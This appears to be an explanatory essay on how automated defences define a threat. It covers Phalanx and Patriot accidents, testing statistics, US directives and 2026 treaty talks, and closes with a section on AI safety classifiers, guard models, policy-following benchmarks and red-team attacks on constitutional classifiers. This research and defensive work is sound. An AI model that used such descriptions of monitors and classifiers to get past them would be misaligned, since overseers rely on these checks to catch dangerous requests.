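Davidovic's other objection is close to Bode and Watts's own view. When operators in a trial wrongly distrust a system, its developers adjust the screen or the training until the operators agree with it more often. The operators still press a button, but mainly because the designers have made agreement easy. Davidovic calls this "pretend human control". All three agree that the final approval can be meaningless. Bode and Watts would use law to make it meaningful again, while Davidovic would look for other safeguards or, in some cases, not use the weapon.

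### Evidence that could separate the views

The most direct test would run the same recorded tracks through the same guard under automatic fire, human veto and human approval, and count both shots at harmless aircraft and missed attacks. The tracks would need to include airliners, silent friendly jets and real attacks. Operators would have to face them after hours of quiet, without knowing when they would appear, because an alert volunteer in a short trial would do much better than Hawley's bored crew.

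Such a trial would need about 2,300 harmless tracks in each mode to distinguish a false engagement rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent. If each track came at the end of an eight-hour watch, that would take more than 18,000 hours per mode. Testers could use fewer tracks by concentrating on difficult ones, but the results would then be a less reliable guide to ordinary service.

Armed forces may already have evidence in their logs that is easier to get. The useful figures are how often operators overrule the system and how often they are right to do so. If operators almost never overrule it, or are wrong about as often as the system when they do, Bode and Watts's description is accurate. If they stop most of the false engagements and few of the real ones, they add a great deal. The logs would also have to show how long each operator had to decide, since people who help when they have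 a minute may not help when they have five seconds.

Researchers could test the claim about limits by comparing guards with similar crews but different restrictions on place, time and target. If false engagements almost disappear under tight limits, whatever the operator does, the limits are providing most of the protection.

No trial result would settle the whole disagreement. Davidovic thinks the case for a person in the loop depends on whether having one works better, so if the unsupervised gun made fewer errors, that would be a reason to remove the operator. Bode and Watts want someone who understands the situation to be in control when the gun fires, so they would presumably take the same result as a reason to restrict the gun.

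## When a threat has ended and where the shots land

Whether a person or the software opens fire, the gun needs a rule for when to stop. A damaged missile may still reach the ship if the gun stops too soon, but firing for too long uses up ammunition and sends more rounds in a direction where other people may be. On Phalanx, the software normally decides when to stop. According to NavWeaps, a single mounting handles every step from search to kill assessment (the judgement that a target is destroyed) and ceasefire.

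### How Phalanx judges a kill

Stoner's NavWeaps essay defines a hard kill as one where the target vanishes from the radar, having blown up or crashed into the sea, and a soft kill as one where its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. Phalanx has to detect soft kills because a solid naval round that doesn't set off the warhead only makes holes in the missile, and the air rushing past then tears it apart.

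Both signs can appear while a missile is still intact. A missile flying just above the waves may briefly disappear from radar, and one that swerves on purpose also changes direction abruptly. The essay links the abrupt change to a breakup, but how the software recognises a breakup is not public.

Even if the gun stops firing the moment a target breaks up, some rounds are already in the air. The early gun fired 50 rounds a second, and a round needs at least 0.9 seconds to reach a target 1 km away, so about 45 rounds are still in flight at that moment. Each second of delay in ceasing fire adds 50 more, and continuous fire would empty the early gun's magazine in about 20 seconds. In the Block 1 upgrade, designers changed the ceasefire rule to match the length of a burst to the type of target, which saved ammunition for other threats.

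### Wreckage that still meets the tests

A destroyed missile keeps moving. Suppose a target drone is flying straight at the ship at 200 m/s, 50 m above the water, and a gun hits it 1,200 m away. Ignoring air resistance, the wreck falls for 3.2 seconds and hits the water about 560 m short of the ship. Throughout the fall, it is still fast and getting closer, and the straight-line path used in the closest-approach formula always passes within 90 m of the ship. With the 100 m margin used earlier, the wreck would meet all three motion tests until it hit the water.

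When the wreck of a target still meets the system's criteria for a threat, only the kill assessment stops the gun from firing at it. If the radar loses the wreck and picks it up again, the software may start a new track with no record of the hit, which would look like a new attack.

Predicting where the wreck will land, as Iron Dome does with rockets, would show that it will fall short. That works only if the object has stopped flying. A damaged missile with its engine running and wings intact may not fall like a rocket, so a gun set to ignore it could fail to stop a real threat.

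Wreckage can also be dangerous. In February 1983, the frigate USS Antrim shot down a target drone at close range in an exercise off the US East Coast. Debris bounced off the sea and struck the ship, and the drone's remaining fuel started a fire. A civilian instructor on board died. So a designer cannot simply program a gun to ignore anything it has already hit, although additional solid rounds might do little to stop loose debris.

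The opposite error apparently killed an officer on another ship. On 11 October 1989, the cargo ship USS El Paso was exercising with the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. The Navy said at the time that objects fired from El Paso's Phalanx had struck two sailors on Iwo Jima. One of them, the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, died. According to later accounts, the gun had already hit its target drone and fired at it again as it fell, and the rounds hit Iwo Jima's bridge.

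If the later accounts are right, the threat definition failed, because the rule for stopping fire did not work on a falling wreck that still met the motion tests. The Navy's first statement gave no cause, so an equipment fault is also possible. Either way, the people running the exercise had left a crewed ship within reach of the rounds.

A gun that follows a falling target also becomes more dangerous to other ships, because its barrel lowers with the target. A barrel pointed at a drone 1 km away and 50 m up is about 3 degrees above the horizontal. When the wreck has fallen to 5 m, the angle is 0.3 degrees, and rounds that miss travel low across the water.

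### Jarrett and the decoy cloud

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island, with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. Missouri launched chaff, radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* cites an estimate from Missouri's former executive officer that four rounds hit the battleship. Most had lost so much energy that they bounced off. One went through thin metal and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

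Accounts differ on what prompted the chaff. The Department of Defense and Stoner say the burst came during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* instead describes a second alarm later that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned of a missile. In this account, Jarrett's gun fired at chaff launched against a missile that did not exist. The War Zone's version is more specific about which ships were there, and the official one relies partly on an officer's memory, but neither is conclusive.

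The Department of Defense and Stoner also say that the gun malfunctioned, but neither names a broken part, and the official account says only that it happened "for some reason". A working gun might have done the same. According to The War Zone, the chaff came down between the two ships, so it had moved towards Jarrett, and none of the three tests checks whether an object is a decoy.

Chaff soon drifts no faster than the wind, so the speed test should have excluded it. The test uses the speed that the software calculates, which could be wrong for a spreading cloud because the cloud has no single position to measure. The search radar sweeps past each object every two-thirds of a second. If one bundle opened 100 m nearer to Jarrett than the last, and the software joined the two echoes into one track, the track would seem to approach at 150 m/s. This is only one possible explanation, and a radar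 that checked the speed by Doppler shift might reject such a track.

The remedy depends on whether the gun was faulty or the chaff met its tests for a threat. A technician can repair a faulty gun. If the chaff met the tests, any similar gun left in automatic near a friendly ship's decoys could repeat the mistake, and crews would need to use a different operating mode or keep more distance. There is too little evidence to tell whether the equipment or the definition of a threat failed, and the word "malfunction" does not rule out a failure of the definition.

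### Yugiri and the aircraft in front of the target

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6E Intruder during an exercise in the Pacific west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a radar-reflecting target for the ship's Phalanx gun. A person was in control of the gun when it hit the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected, and Yugiri rescued them.

The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996) quotes a Japanese navy official who thought a mechanical problem might be to blame. Four months later, Japan's Defense Agency blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to catch the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). Stoner adds that the gun was in manual control and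 its radar had locked on to the Intruder.

The official finding is convincing, but the definition did not help the officer. An aircraft and the target behind it fly the same path at the same speed, so the motion tests cannot distinguish them. The aircraft also arrives first, so the definition makes it the more imminent threat.

A longer cable could have let the closing test distinguish the aircraft from the target. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996) cites a senior Japanese defence official as saying that the cable was 100 yards long, whereas aircraft typically tow such targets as much as three miles behind them. With three miles of cable, an aircraft that flies over the ship is already more than 3 km past it when the target comes within the gun's effective range of 1.5 km, so the closing test would discard the aircraft as outbound. With 100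 yards of cable, at 150 m/s, the aircraft is only 0.6 seconds ahead of the target, so both are inbound when the target comes within range.

Stoner was serving on the destroyer USS Halsey Powell in 1967 when its gun-aiming radar locked on to a tow cable and began to follow it towards the aircraft. A shell burst about halfway along the cable and cut it. The operators had already been warned that this radar tended to follow tow cables.

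### Lohatla

The deadliest of these accidents involved no threat definition. On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers at the Lohatla training centre were firing eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns at targets on the ground. The guns stood in a row, 20 m apart, according to the defence minister's statement to Parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung fully to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

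Early reports suggested that the gun's computer was out of control. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote that a "computerised" gun had swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. Lekota put the burst at 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) says it lasted an eighth of a second, which cannot be right, since even 15 shots in that time would require a single barrel to fire 7,200 rounds a minute, far more than a Phalanx fires with six barrels. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. Both lower shell counts are more believable than hundreds.

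The official inquiry found an equipment failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. If those ten were spread at random, any group of eight guns had about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Two days earlier, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without exposing the danger.

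The inquiry and the police cleared the software and found no human negligence. Richard Young, a defence computing specialist whom Engelbrecht interviewed, disagreed about negligence, saying the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops. These would have kept the gun inside its permitted arc and cut its power if it reached the edge. Outsiders cannot easily judge his objection. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, a later defence minister confirmed that the report was complete, but the armed forces treated its findings as too sensitive to publish.

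The choice of operating mode had also removed a safeguard. In electric mode, the gun's computer keeps the barrels inside boundaries that the crew sets in advance. That day the guns were in manual mode, where those boundaries did not apply. The barrels were aimed at the target and held by a clamp that was supposed to prevent any sideways movement. Even in electric mode, the boundaries might not have held a gun with a broken turning mechanism.

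### Who stands behind the target

Phalanx's three tests and its rule for judging a kill describe only the target. They don't account for whoever is behind it, although most of the rounds in a burst miss and keep going. If a real missile had flown towards Jarrett from between Jarrett and the battleship Missouri, classifying it as a threat would have been correct, but the same rounds could still have hit Missouri. A better target profile would not prevent this, so the threat definition should also require a clear line of fire as far as the rounds can travel.

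The naval rounds can fly 5.5 km, nearly four times their effective range, so the area they can reach is about 14 times as large as the area in which the gun is likely to hit anything. Missouri was well outside effective range. Unlike the land version's shells, the naval rounds do not self-destruct in flight.

A neighbouring ship 270 m long, side-on at 4 km, covers about 4 degrees of the horizon, or roughly 1 per cent of the full circle. If targets came from random directions, about one in 100 would have that ship directly behind it, and five such neighbours would raise the figure to about one in 20. The real chance depends on the formation. When a missile from the open sea attacks a ship on the edge of a group, there is normally no friendly ship behind the missile.

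A gun that never fired when a friendly ship was behind the target would fail to stop some threats. In combat, firing may still be the better choice, because the two missiles that hit Stark killed 37 people, while Jarrett's stray rounds hurt nobody. In an exercise there is no attack to stop, so nothing justifies the risk to the friendly ship and the gun should hold fire.

The barriers that armed forces use against stray rounds would have helped in different accidents.

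| Barrier | El Paso | Jarrett | Yugiri | Lohatla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops that limit how far the gun turns | No | No | No | Probably, if fitted |
| No-fire sector around friendly ships or guns | Yes, if up to date | Yes, if up to date | No | Unclear; unavailable in manual |
| More distance | Yes, beyond 5.5 km | Yes, beyond 5.5 km | Probably, with a longer cable | Little help |
| Keeping the gun out of automatic | Probably | Probably | Already in manual | Already in manual |

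Stoner writes that software and mechanical stops prevent Phalanx from firing into its own ship. NavWeaps lists the mount as turning about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves a 60-degree gap that the gun cannot cover. These limits are fixed relative to the ship, so they cannot protect a nearby vessel whose bearing keeps changing.

A no-fire sector protecting a neighbouring ship has to move with that ship. If the ship is 4 km away and crossing the line of sight at 10 m/s, its bearing changes by almost 9 degrees a minute. One end of the ship would be outside a 4-degree sector centred on it within seconds, and the whole ship would be outside in under 30 seconds. Nobody could update the sector by hand that quickly, so the gun would need a continuous feed of friendly positions from the ship's other equipment. A much wider sector would cover the neighbouring ship for longer but leave more directions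 undefended.

Spreading ships more than 5.5 km apart would put them out of reach of one another's Phalanx rounds without requiring a data feed. This would barely affect the guns' usefulness, since each one protects only its own ship, but it could make it harder for ships to cover one another with longer-range missiles. At Lohatla, the layout mattered more than the spacing. In a straight row, a gun that swings 90 degrees points at all the others at once, and an extra 20 m between them would hardly have slowed the shells.

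Crews also need to check that a gun is empty when they don't intend to fire it. In May 1994, sailors on the cruiser USS Lake Erie were testing the firing circuit of the ship's Phalanx while berthed at Pearl Harbor. They had not properly done the required inspections, and two live rounds were still in the ammunition feed. The gun fired both over land. The Navy believes they came down in undeveloped mountains near the town of Aiea, and nobody reported any injuries or damage.

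## Testing and approving a threat definition

A threat definition can fail by missing an attack or by treating harmless traffic as a threat. Testers therefore have to send attacks at the guard to see whether it stops them, and harmless traffic past it to see whether it holds fire. Most published trials of ship guns and vehicle protection systems covered only attacks, so a gun that fired at everything in the sky could do well in them.

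### Friendly aircraft in the test

DOT&E's *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* describes a year of Patriot trials that began in November 2004, about a year and a half after the two shootdowns in Iraq. In five flight tests, the Army fired 12 interceptors at six targets, all standing in for enemy weapons, and hit four of the targets. In one test, the battery received a false signal that a launch had failed and fired a third missile, and all three missed. Live firing is good at exposing faults like this because it tests everything from the radar to the interceptor. But it is too expensive to repeat thousands of times, and crewed aircraft can safely take part only if the launchers cannot fire.

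DOT&E wanted more simulators that feed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment, which processes them as if they were in the air. It wrote that testers needed realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft", to judge a whole battalion. Evaluators can then count shots at friendly aircraft as well as incoming missiles that the battalion fails to stop. Testing a whole battalion matters because in 2003 several Patriot units misidentified the same F/A-18 and reinforced one another's mistake, which a test of one battery would not reproduce.

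The office also recommended testing during joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft and sensors. A simulator can run thousands of tracks, but only in situations that somebody thought to program. An exercise produces far fewer tracks, but it includes real transponders that fail and real pilots who stray off course.

Testers can add decoys and clutter drawn from past accidents, such as a drifting chaff cloud, the wreck of a drone the gun has already hit, machine-gun fire at a high angle, or a flock of cranes. They should also introduce realistic faults, such as missing IFF codes or a radar misaligned with north, to check whether the definition still works when the equipment does not.

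Article 36 calls for tests to find everything that matches a target profile, including things nobody meant to attack. If the profile is a simple motion check, an engineer can work out most of these matches on paper. If designers built the profile with machine learning, the software may react to features that no person would notice, and a false match may look nothing like the real target. Testers then cannot list the dangerous cases by imagining them, so they have to sample real traffic widely.

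The test should include the crew too, since operators choose the mode and decide what a silent transponder means. DOT&E pointed out that its simulators would also be useful for training. That is a good use of them, but evaluators need to keep some test tracks out of training, because a crew will do better on tracks it has already practised.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a guard wrongly fires at a fraction p of harmless objects. The chance that it makes no mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean result would be surprising, so testers can rule out an error rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is where

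(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The table applies this to an imaginary test programme that can manage 100 live passes a day or 1,000 simulated tracks an hour.

| Trials without an error | Error rate is probably below | Time with live passes | Time with simulated tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
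| 48 | 6% | Half a day | 3 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 3 days | 18 minutes |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 days | 30 hours |
| 1,500,000 | 0.0002% | 41 years | 2 months |

The top row covers the 48 shots at a Trophy-equipped tank, which concern missed threats, not false engagements. The bottom row shows how many trials without an error it would take to show that a guard does better than Patriot's rough rate in Iraq of two errors per million observations. If one error occurred, testers would need about 2.4 million trials to support the same claim. If engineers then changed the profile to fix the error, the earlier trials would strictly be evidence about a different profile.

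On these numbers, only live testing is far too slow, but the simulator's two-month estimate assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1.5 million tracks are small variations on 200 recorded flights, they may provide little more evidence than 200 independent trials, which would give a limit of 1.5 per cent.

Testers need far fewer trials if they know where the errors are. Suppose that a guard fires at friendly aircraft only when they have a dead transponder and are descending like a missile, and that one friendly pass in 10,000 is like this. To keep the overall error rate below two in a million, the guard has to be wrong in fewer than 2 per cent of those passes, and 150 clean trials of that situation would show that. The calculation is valid only if the situation really is that rare and no other situation causes errors, and testers cannot check either condition with the 150 trials.

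An error rate measured on a peacetime test range is likely to be too low for war. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict, because enemies hack and deceive them and because they interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways.

### What the incident record leaves out

Some of these systems have been running for decades, but their public service records are not enough to calculate an error rate. That requires a count of errors and a count of encounters, and only some of the errors and almost none of the encounters are public. Even for Patriot in Iraq, where the number of sorties is known, the Defense Science Board could only estimate how many times the batteries had observed friendly aircraft.

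Secrecy keeps some errors out of the public record. DOT&E put details of the Patriot tests in a classified report, and South Africa never published its inquiry into the deaths at Lohatla. The incidents that do become public are also a biased sample, because a government can't hide the loss of an airliner for long but may never announce that a gun fired at a seabird in mid-ocean. Near-misses are more common than accidents and could reveal much more, but they mostly become public by luck. For example, the public knows about the Phalanx that followed a Boeing 737 because of a video.

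Suppose a type of guard has two known false engagements. There might be two more that nobody reported, and the guard might have observed anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million harmless objects. Its error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 40 per million harmless objects. Records like this can show that a kind of failure can happen, and so belongs in the test, but they are nearly useless for comparing one guard with another.

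A draft US defence bill would improve the record. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the bill's provisions for a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses, and its requirement that weapons record how they selected targets. Those records might also supply the missing count of ordinary encounters, provided someone is required to compile it.

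### Who can approve a guard in the United States

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

The directive exempts many automated guards from the senior review. A guard qualifies if an operator supervises it, it engages "materiel" targets (objects, not people), and it provides local defence against attacks that are very fast or numerous. It must also defend an installation with people in it or the crewed vehicle or ship that carries it. The 2023 version added guards that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Phalanx and Trophy fit the description. A robotic sentry that fired at people without human approval would need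 the senior review, but the directive does not ban it.

The exemption makes sense for weapons that have no time to wait for a person and have served for many years. However, limiting it to "materiel" targets protects people less than it seems to, because a crewed jet counts as materiel. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen was defending its own battery against what looked like a fast missile. Exempt guard systems still need realistic testing, and the directive requires new tests if a change, including one from machine learning, alters how the system operates.

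The directive's 2023 text was still in force in the summer of 2026. The Arms Control Association treated it as current in July, and Sari quotes it in a paper finished no earlier than August. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has amended it since. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update. The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own.

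The same draft would make DOT&E responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon also wants to move faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Quick approval need not mean poor testing, but finding rare errors would still take many trials, with fewer testers to run them.

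### Verifying a target nobody has seen yet

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. No test result can fulfill this duty for them. A commander who switches on an automated guard can check only the description of a target, perhaps hours before anything matches it.

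Sari splits the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object to be targeted. The last part cannot happen until something has matched the profile, so Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying a target when switching the system on.

On a ship with Phalanx, for example, a commander can decide in advance that a fast object on a collision course in a certain area will be a lawful target. Test results give some indication of how reliable the radar is. But the gun itself gathers the information about a particular object and selects it as a target, with perhaps 12 seconds left. If that object is a returning jet, the commander's legal judgement did not cover it.

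The ICRC starts from the principle that only people can make legal judgements. Nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is running, so the commander must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is on. Sari reads this as requiring commanders to complete verification before launch, which he thinks is impossible.

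The two positions are closer than that suggests. The ICRC also writes that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves, and that people must cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military. The two still disagree about the status of the machine's matching. The ICRC considers it a technical process that cannot take on any of the legal duty, while Sari treats it as part of target selection. Sari's view makes it harder to maintain that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

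In the ICRC's view, testers have to find everything that could match the profile, because the commander's judgement has to cover all of it. In Sari's view, even excellent advance judgement is not enough, and the guard or its crew also needs a way to check the particular object. The Patriot battery that had not loaded the common IFF codes lacked one of its best ways to do this.

### Profiles that some would ban

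Article 36 proposes banning some target profiles however well they do in tests. It would ban profiles that represent people, mainly because it objects to killing anyone on the basis of a few data points. It would also ban profiles that users cannot understand and profiles that the system can change while in use, since the commander would not have approved the changed version. Operators could still load a new profile between uses if somebody had approved it and the commander understood it. The adjustable speed limits on Phalanx would presumably be acceptable under the same conditions.

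Article 36 also worries about exclusions, such as a rule that a weapon holds fire when it recognises an ambulance. Civilians would then need to look like civilians to the software. The weapon may also seem safer, so commanders might use it in places they would otherwise avoid. Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire, as long as the crew still supervises it just as closely.

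The ICRC, which has called for binding rules since 2021, similarly wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The treaty would let other autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It would also limit how long, how widely and how often they could fire, keep them away from civilians, and require effective supervision wherever feasible.

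The ICRC counts close-in guns and active protection systems as autonomous weapons, so these limits would apply to them. A naval gun in open water could comply fairly easily, but Trophy would have more difficulty. Read literally, the rule about civilians would require a tank crew to switch it off in a town, where someone with an RPG can get closest. The ICRC describes the limits as a combination, so negotiators could perhaps make an exception for a system that only stops incoming rockets.

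Banning weapons that target people would change little for today's armies, because the reported users of robotic sentries keep a person in charge of firing. Enforcing the ban would be more difficult. DODAAM's turret can run in any of the three operating modes, and under the ICRC's definition it would be legal if a person had to approve firing but illegal if a person could only veto it, so an inspector could not tell by looking at the gun whether its owner was complying.

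### No treaty yet

Opponents of a treaty argue the existing laws of war are enough. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this view to Russia, which also wants humanitarian concerns balanced against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. The argument has some merit, since even the ICRC thinks rigorous legal reviews under existing law should already produce many of the limits it proposes. But each state reviews its own weapons, and states disagree about what the law requires. The organisation Article 36 also says no existing rule explicitly covers a weapon that develops its own target profile.

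These disagreements reached a critical point in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

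Løvold (2026) favours a treaty, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* gives a detailed account of how the wording changed on the last night of talks. Delegates began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 3.30 on the Saturday morning, after Russian objections, they had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The expert group will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

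The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks states that want such rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Anti-personnel mines are a precedent. Most states banned them in a separate treaty in 1997, after states had agreed only to restrict them under the same convention. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined that ban.

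## How general AI guardians are told what a threat is

A general AI guardian is an AI system that watches for danger and may act against it in many settings, such as conversations with a chatbot or commands on a company's computers. Ship guns and sentry turrets detect a few kinds of physical attack, but a general AI guardian mostly judges text and computer commands, which have no speed or heading to measure. A dangerous request can have the same wording as a harmless one and differ only in who sent it and why.

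The idea of such a guardian dates from about 2016, when Amitai and Oren Etzioni called for "AI Guardians", programs that oversee other AI programs, in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. They argued that people could not do this alone, because AI systems keep learning after release and can become too complex even for their programmers to follow. One proposed guardian would run in a self-driving car and check that it did not learn to speed by copying human drivers. Another might warn a military contractor whose computers were repeatedly hacked, and suspend its clearance if it ignored the warnings. The Etzionis wrote that a guardian need not be smarter than the system it oversees, just as a household circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring it protects. They also wanted people to be able to switch off every guardian.

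Comparing the Etzionis' guardians to a circuit breaker makes their task look easier than it is. A circuit breaker's threat definition is little more than a limit on the current, while the guardians would have to apply laws and moral values. The essay only sketches how to write those down. Researchers could express them formally, or train software on dilemmas labelled with the right outcome. The essay also mentions automatic emergency brakes as an example of machines making their own choices. Drivers complained that these brakes stopped the car for no reason, which endangered nearby cars.

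Three kinds of general guardian are now in use. Safeguards on AI models block dangerous requests, permission checkers approve or stop the actions of AI agents (models that can run commands by themselves), and network defences isolate suspicious machines or accounts.

### Categories and written policies

Chatbot safeguards have traditionally defined unsafe content with a list of categories, such as threats, hate speech or instructions for self-harm. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and developers use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier is never given the policy the labellers followed. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

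OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model, released in October 2025, is given a policy along with each post it checks. A developer writes the policy in ordinary language, for example to pick out posts on a video game forum that discuss cheating. The model reasons about the policy and the post, then gives a verdict, and the developer decides what happens to a flagged post. The developer can rewrite the policy and apply the new version straight away. OpenAI has since added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

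To test the model, OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version was correct 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent for OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The model's accuracy on each policy could be much higher. For example, if there were ten policies and the model was right about each one 92.6 per cent of the time, independently, it would match all ten in about 46 per cent of cases. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or separate false alarms from missed threats.

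OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from a policy. Reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of computing power, so for biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and has Safety Reasoner review only that. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power in some launches.

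There is evidence that some guard models follow written policies poorly. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested whether models could name exactly the rules that content broke. In one set of results, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 56.8 per cent on the simplest policies, but 12.1 and 2.1 per cent on two harder levels, which involved rules that depend on one another and unfamiliar frameworks.

*LPG* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers took content that broke a policy and deleted only the rule it broke, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. A small general-purpose model changed its verdict in 64 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36 per cent. It had probably learned in training what unsafe content looks like and kept flagging it regardless of the policy. A developer who relied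 on the written policy would then be wrong about which definition of a threat the model was using.

The format of the policy also affects a guard's error rates. *PolicyGuard* (2026) used 927 prompts to test a guard against data leaks through AI coding tools. With the policy in ordinary prose, the guard missed 3.5 per cent of the leaks and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of the harmless prompts. With the same policy as structured data, it missed 7.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent. With a one-line instruction, it missed about 40 per cent, though one line can hardly contain everything in the full policy.

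### Rules that generate training examples

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines written rules with a trained classifier. The rules, called a "constitution", state in ordinary language what is allowed and what is not. For instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Developers use the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and disallowed content, then train the classifier on them. The classifier applies what it learned from these examples rather than the constitution itself, which people can read and debate.

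The harmless examples therefore need as much care as the dangerous ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an openly available classifier trained in a similar way on about 1.26 million examples. Harmful requests make up 35 per cent, almost 48 per cent are harmless requests that come close to breaking a particular rule, and the rest are ordinary harmless requests. The near-misses serve much the same purpose as the friendly aircraft that testers wanted in Patriot trials, but they help to set the definition of a threat as well as test it.

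Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a two-stage version. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes little computation, screens every exchange, and only those it flags go to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can flag exchanges broadly because a mistaken flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Trophy can similarly warn the crew about a rocket without firing at it.

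In a month of real traffic, the new system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. Missed threats are harder to count because nobody knows how many dangerous requests got through, so Anthropic had testers attack the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but paid testers may not attack the way real attackers do.

### A safeguard that launched too broad

Anthropic chose to accept many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Research on a treatment and research on a weapon can involve the same steps, and the company did not yet have a classifier that could separate them well. It therefore blocked almost all biology questions, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, rather than delay the model by weeks or months.

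The reasoning resembles the decision to fire at a rocket that will probably land in a field. The possible loss was catastrophic, and each false alarm did little harm because a less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions. But there were a great many false alarms. Medical professionals and people asking about their own symptoms or lab results lost access to the better model.

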